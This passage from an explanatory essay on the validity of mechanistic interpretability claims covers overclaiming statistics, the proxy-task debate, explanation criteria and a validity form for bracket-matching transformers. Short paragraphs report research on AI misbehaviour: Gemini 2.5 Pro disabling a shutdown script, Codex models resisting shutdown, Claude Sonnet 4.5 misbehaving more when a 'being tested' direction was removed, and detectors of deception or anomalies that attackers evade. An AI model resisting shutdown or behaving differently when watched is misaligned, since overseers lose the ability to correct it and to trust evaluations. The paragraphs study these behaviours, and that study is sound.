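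Of the 185 scored claims, 53.5% had wording that could suggest a higher rung than the method supports. Most of these were one rung too high (41.1% of scored claims), typically because a paper described the result of an intervention as if it had revealed the whole mechanism. The rest (12.4%) were two rungs too high, as when a paper reported a classifier's accuracy as what a model "encodes". The rate was almost the same in abstracts (53.3%) as elsewhere (52.9%), so lack of space doesn't seem to be the reason.

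Some of these gaps depend on reading ordinary phrases very literally. For example, "the circuit" may only mean the circuit the paper is about. When Joshi and colleagues stopped counting 12 claims whose gap came only from such phrases or from conventional verbs, the rate fell to 47.0%.

Both figures are rough. A language model, Claude Opus 4.5, made the main annotations with human oversight. Seven language models, including Opus 4.5 again, then classified the same claims from identical instructions. The share each model judged too strong ranged from 34% to 66%, and Opus 4.5's share this time was 41.9%. The seven models' agreement about the wording was 0.56, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. This was below the threshold of 0.6 the researchers set in advance. The researchers also didn't use a formally stratified sample, so the rates may not represent the field.

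The paper is also inconsistent about "encodes", one of its most important words. Its instructions to annotators treat the word as counterfactual, but its checklist for researchers gives "X encodes Y" as an example of an associational claim. If researchers trained a classifier and wrote "encodes", their claim would be two rungs too high under the annotators' instructions but correct under the checklist.

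Joshi and colleagues warn that the study measures how readers could interpret the wording, not whether the findings are true. For instance, they counted "may encode" as strongly as "encodes", and one paper with strong wording had results that several groups had replicated. The study is more useful as a guide to writing than as a way to judge the field. The table applies some of the study's common patterns to refusal.

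| Evidence | Wording that goes too far | Wording that fits |
|---|---|---|
| A classifier reads refusal from layer 12 | Layer 12 computes whether to refuse | Refusal is decodable from layer 12 on these prompts |
| Adding a direction raises refusals | This direction controls refusal | Adding this direction at this strength raised refusals on these prompts |
| Deleting some heads stops refusals | These heads are necessary for refusal | Deleting these heads stopped refusals on these prompts |
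| Inserting the activations of some heads causes refusals | We found the refusal circuit | We found a set of heads that is enough to cause refusal on these prompts |

### Is success on a task enough?

Some researchers would rather ask whether a tool works than what exactly it has identified. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), by Nanda's team at Google DeepMind, recommends judging research by *proxy tasks*, which researchers can measure today and which stand in for a goal they can't measure yet, such as catching a future model that hides its aims. A proxy task is good if succeeding at it would convince the researchers that they had come closer to the goal.

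The team came to this view partly through its own work on sparse autoencoders. For much of 2024, it measured progress by how accurately an autoencoder could reconstruct activations with few active features. The reconstruction error fell, but nobody knew how low it had to be for any particular use. The team learned more from checking whether classifiers built on sparse features did better on unfamiliar data. They mostly did not, as in the tests described earlier.

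Joshi and colleagues reply that success on a proxy task supports a broader claim only if it rules out other internal explanations that would also succeed on the proxy but fail at the real goal. Nanda's team gives the example of a lie detector that reacts only to explicit admissions such as "I should lie now". It could get a perfect score on a benchmark and still miss a model that deceives strategically.

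In the audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5 described earlier, the model's rate of misbehavior rose from 0% to about 8% when researchers subtracted the direction associated with being tested. But that direction might also contain something related to misbehavior, in which case subtracting it could have caused the bad behavior instead of revealing it. Nanda's team doubts this but considers it important to check. Researchers could, for instance, subtract unrelated directions of the same size. If the model then misbehaved just as often, the 8% would be much weaker evidence of how it acts when it believes a situation is real.

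Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that was going to shut it down before it had finished a set of math problems. After reading its written reasoning, Nanda's team suspected that conflicting instructions had confused the model. When they told it that shutting down took priority, it always complied. Another group, Palisade, later found that some Codex models occasionally resisted even with this clarification. Confusion is well supported as the explanation for Gemini's behavior in that setting, but not as a general explanation for resistance to shutdown.

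Nanda's team tells researchers to test on different data and to look for ways a proxy could diverge from the goal. Joshi and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has yet tested whether their framework can predict failures. Researchers discovered that sparse features fail on unfamiliar data by trying them on a task. Measured success is a good reason to use a tool again under similar conditions, but claims about different conditions need either a new test or a reason to expect the success to transfer. A theorem about unique features could supply such a reason, but only if someone checks that its assumptions hold where people use the tool.

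### From causes to explanations

Even a well-tested intervention may show only that a component matters and not what it does. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, draw on neuroscience, where researchers have faced this problem for decades. They propose six principles, which amount to these questions:

- How much does the result depend on the way researchers measured it?
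- Is a neuron, a direction, a circuit or something else the right thing to study?
- Does the network use the information that researchers can decode?
- What does the component do, beyond having some effect?
- How do the components depend on one another?
- What stays the same across training runs, tasks and models?

An experiment on zebra finches shows that a brain region can affect a behavior without being essential to it. When researchers briefly silence one region, the bird's singing is disrupted at once. When they destroy that region permanently, the singing suffers for a while and then recovers. The brief silencing had disturbed other regions that receive signals from that one, which made it look more essential to singing than it was. The opposite error can occur in neural networks, where later parts of the network sometimes compensate for a deleted attention head, so the head seems less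 important than it normally is.

Researchers can learn how components depend on one another by disturbing them separately and together. While a mouse waits to make a movement, neurons in both halves of its brain show activity that predicts the movement. When researchers briefly silenced the relevant area in one half, its activity quickly returned to the expected pattern, but when they silenced the area in both halves, the activity did not return before the wait ended. Either half can evidently keep the plan going and restore it in the other. Silencing only one half might have led researchers to conclude that the area hardly mattered.

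The answer to the last question on the list can also change what a claim should be about. Separately trained autoencoders can find different features, but Hu and colleagues cite evidence that the larger subspaces these features occupy are reproducible. If so, researchers should make their claim about the subspace rather than the individual features.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, set four conditions for a valid explanation in this field. The explanation must be about the network itself (not a product built around it), refer to things that exist in the network, trace the causal steps without gaps, and make predictions that could turn out false. Because of the first condition, a valid explanation may not cover everything users see. A chatbot that searches the web or picks the best of several answers can behave in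 ways that its network alone does not explain.

Taken strictly, the requirement to refer to real things would exclude idealizations, and Ayonrinde and Jaburi do contrast such explanations with idealized ones. But they also define *explanatory faithfulness* as a matter of degree. It measures how closely the intermediate activations given by an explanation match those of the network on a stated distribution of inputs. An idealized description can do well by this standard even if it is not exactly true. What counts as close depends on the precision someone needs and on the way they measure it. Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues (2026), in *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability*, make this explicit by requiring

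d(component, reconstruction) ≤ ε,

where the reconstruction is what someone could rebuild from the explanation of that component alone. The user chooses the distance d, the inputs on which to measure it and the tolerance ε.

Several explanations may pass these tests and still contradict each other. In *Evaluating Explanations*, their companion paper, Ayonrinde and Jaburi mention two research groups that explained the same network's solution to the same task in incompatible ways. To choose between explanations, they give most weight to three qualities. A good explanation is simple, it predicts results that were not available when someone proposed it, and it is *hard to vary*. They define the last of these with the score

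log P(data | E) − k(E),

where E is the explanation and k(E) its complexity. An explanation is hard to vary if no small change to it raises the score. Suppose a rule about refusal fails on one prompt, and its author adds an exception for that prompt. If the exception improves the fit by 3 bits but takes 10 bits to state, the score falls by 7.

This helps to recognize excuses, but the result depends on how one measures complexity, and Ayonrinde and Jaburi say the field has not settled on a measure. They also worry that explanations based on sparse autoencoders are too easy to vary. Some active features hardly affect the network's output, so someone could change them freely without making the explanation's predictions worse.

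### A validity statement

Researchers using the checklist by Joshi and colleagues state what they measured, the rungs of their method and claim, which alternatives they have not ruled out, what they varied, and where the claim applies. The form below builds on this checklist, but none of its sources proposes the whole form. The cutoff and the error come from effective theories, the baseline and the known failures from tests of stand-in models, and the warning sign from work on detecting anomalies.

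The right-hand column fills it in for one of Friedman and colleagues' simplified versions of their bracket-matching networks, the one that kept four dimensions of the keys and queries.

| Entry | What to state | The bracket-matching stand-in |
|---|---|---|
| Target network and version | The exact network, or the class of networks that researchers sampled | Two-layer transformers trained on brackets nested up to 10 deep |
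| Observable | What the description has to get right | The predicted closing bracket, at least 10 positions after its opening bracket |
| Inputs tested | Which inputs, and how researchers chose them | New strings with familiar patterns, with new patterns, and with deeper nesting |
| Interventions tested | Internal changes whose effects researchers compared in both models | None beyond the simplification itself |
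| Cutoff | What the description leaves out | Everything in the second layer's keys and queries outside the four directions that varied most on 1,000 training strings |
| Measured error and baseline | How often the two models differ, and how a simple alternative does | Almost no disagreement on familiar patterns, but a correct bracket-matching program would do as well |
| Alternatives not ruled out | Other explanations that fit the same results | Other mechanisms that find the right bracket on familiar patterns |
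| Known failures | Where the description is already known to be wrong | New patterns, which the network handles almost perfectly |
| Sign that the domain has been left | Something a user can check before relying on the description | A pattern of opening and closing that is absent from the training data, or nesting deeper than 10 |

A blank entry also shows readers what researchers have no basis to claim. If they tested no interventions, for example, they should not claim to know how the network would respond to one. The version matters because a behavior can change a lot from one release to the next, as it did between Claude Fable 5.1 and 5.2 in the cheating experiment described earlier.

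On familiar patterns, the original network always chose the right bracket, so any program that matches brackets correctly would agree with it every time, even if the program worked nothing like the network. The stand-in's near-perfect agreement is evidence that four dimensions are enough to produce the right answers there, but not that the network gets its answers from those four dimensions alone. On new patterns, the correct program would predict the network better than the stand-in does. On deeper nesting, the program would agree with the network only about 75% of the time, because that is how often the network is right.

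*Transformers are uninterpretable with myopic methods* (2023), a study of transformers trained on similar bracket strings, finds many different solutions to the task. In theory, a network can do well on both familiar and unfamiliar strings even if it spreads its attention uniformly. Researchers therefore cannot infer how a network's attention works from its correct bracket matching, and they may misjudge the whole network if they look at one component at a time. Testing interventions, the entry left empty in the form, would narrow down the alternatives.

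A warning sign that a claim no longer holds is useful only if people can check it without knowing what the network will do. For a network trained on strings of brackets, a short program can compare a new string's pattern with the training data and count its nesting depth. Nobody has such a clear test of whether a request to a chatbot resembles its training data. A detector of unusual activations could serve as a warning sign, but researchers would have to report how many known failures it catches and how often it raises a false alarm. They should also say whether they tested it against attackers, who have evaded such detectors.

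Lee and colleagues argue that interpretability claims must be falsifiable, reproducible and predictive before anyone can use them to evaluate a model. A completed form helps with all three. In the bracket example, frequent disagreement on familiar patterns would refute the claim, and another group would know which networks, strings and directions to use to test for such disagreement.

Without the form, someone might summarize the bracket experiment like this:

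> The network matches brackets using four dimensions of attention.

This sounds modest, but "matches brackets" covers every string, including the new patterns on which the stand-in fails, and "using" describes how the network works. A corrected claim would be:

> In these two-layer transformers, keeping only four dimensions of the second layer's keys and queries left almost all predictions unchanged on familiar bracket patterns. More predictions changed on new patterns, so the networks rely on other dimensions there.

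Unlike the summary, the longer corrected version states that something outside the four dimensions helps the network handle new patterns. Researchers can try to identify it by adding dimensions back a few at a time and checking which ones restore the network's predictions on those patterns.
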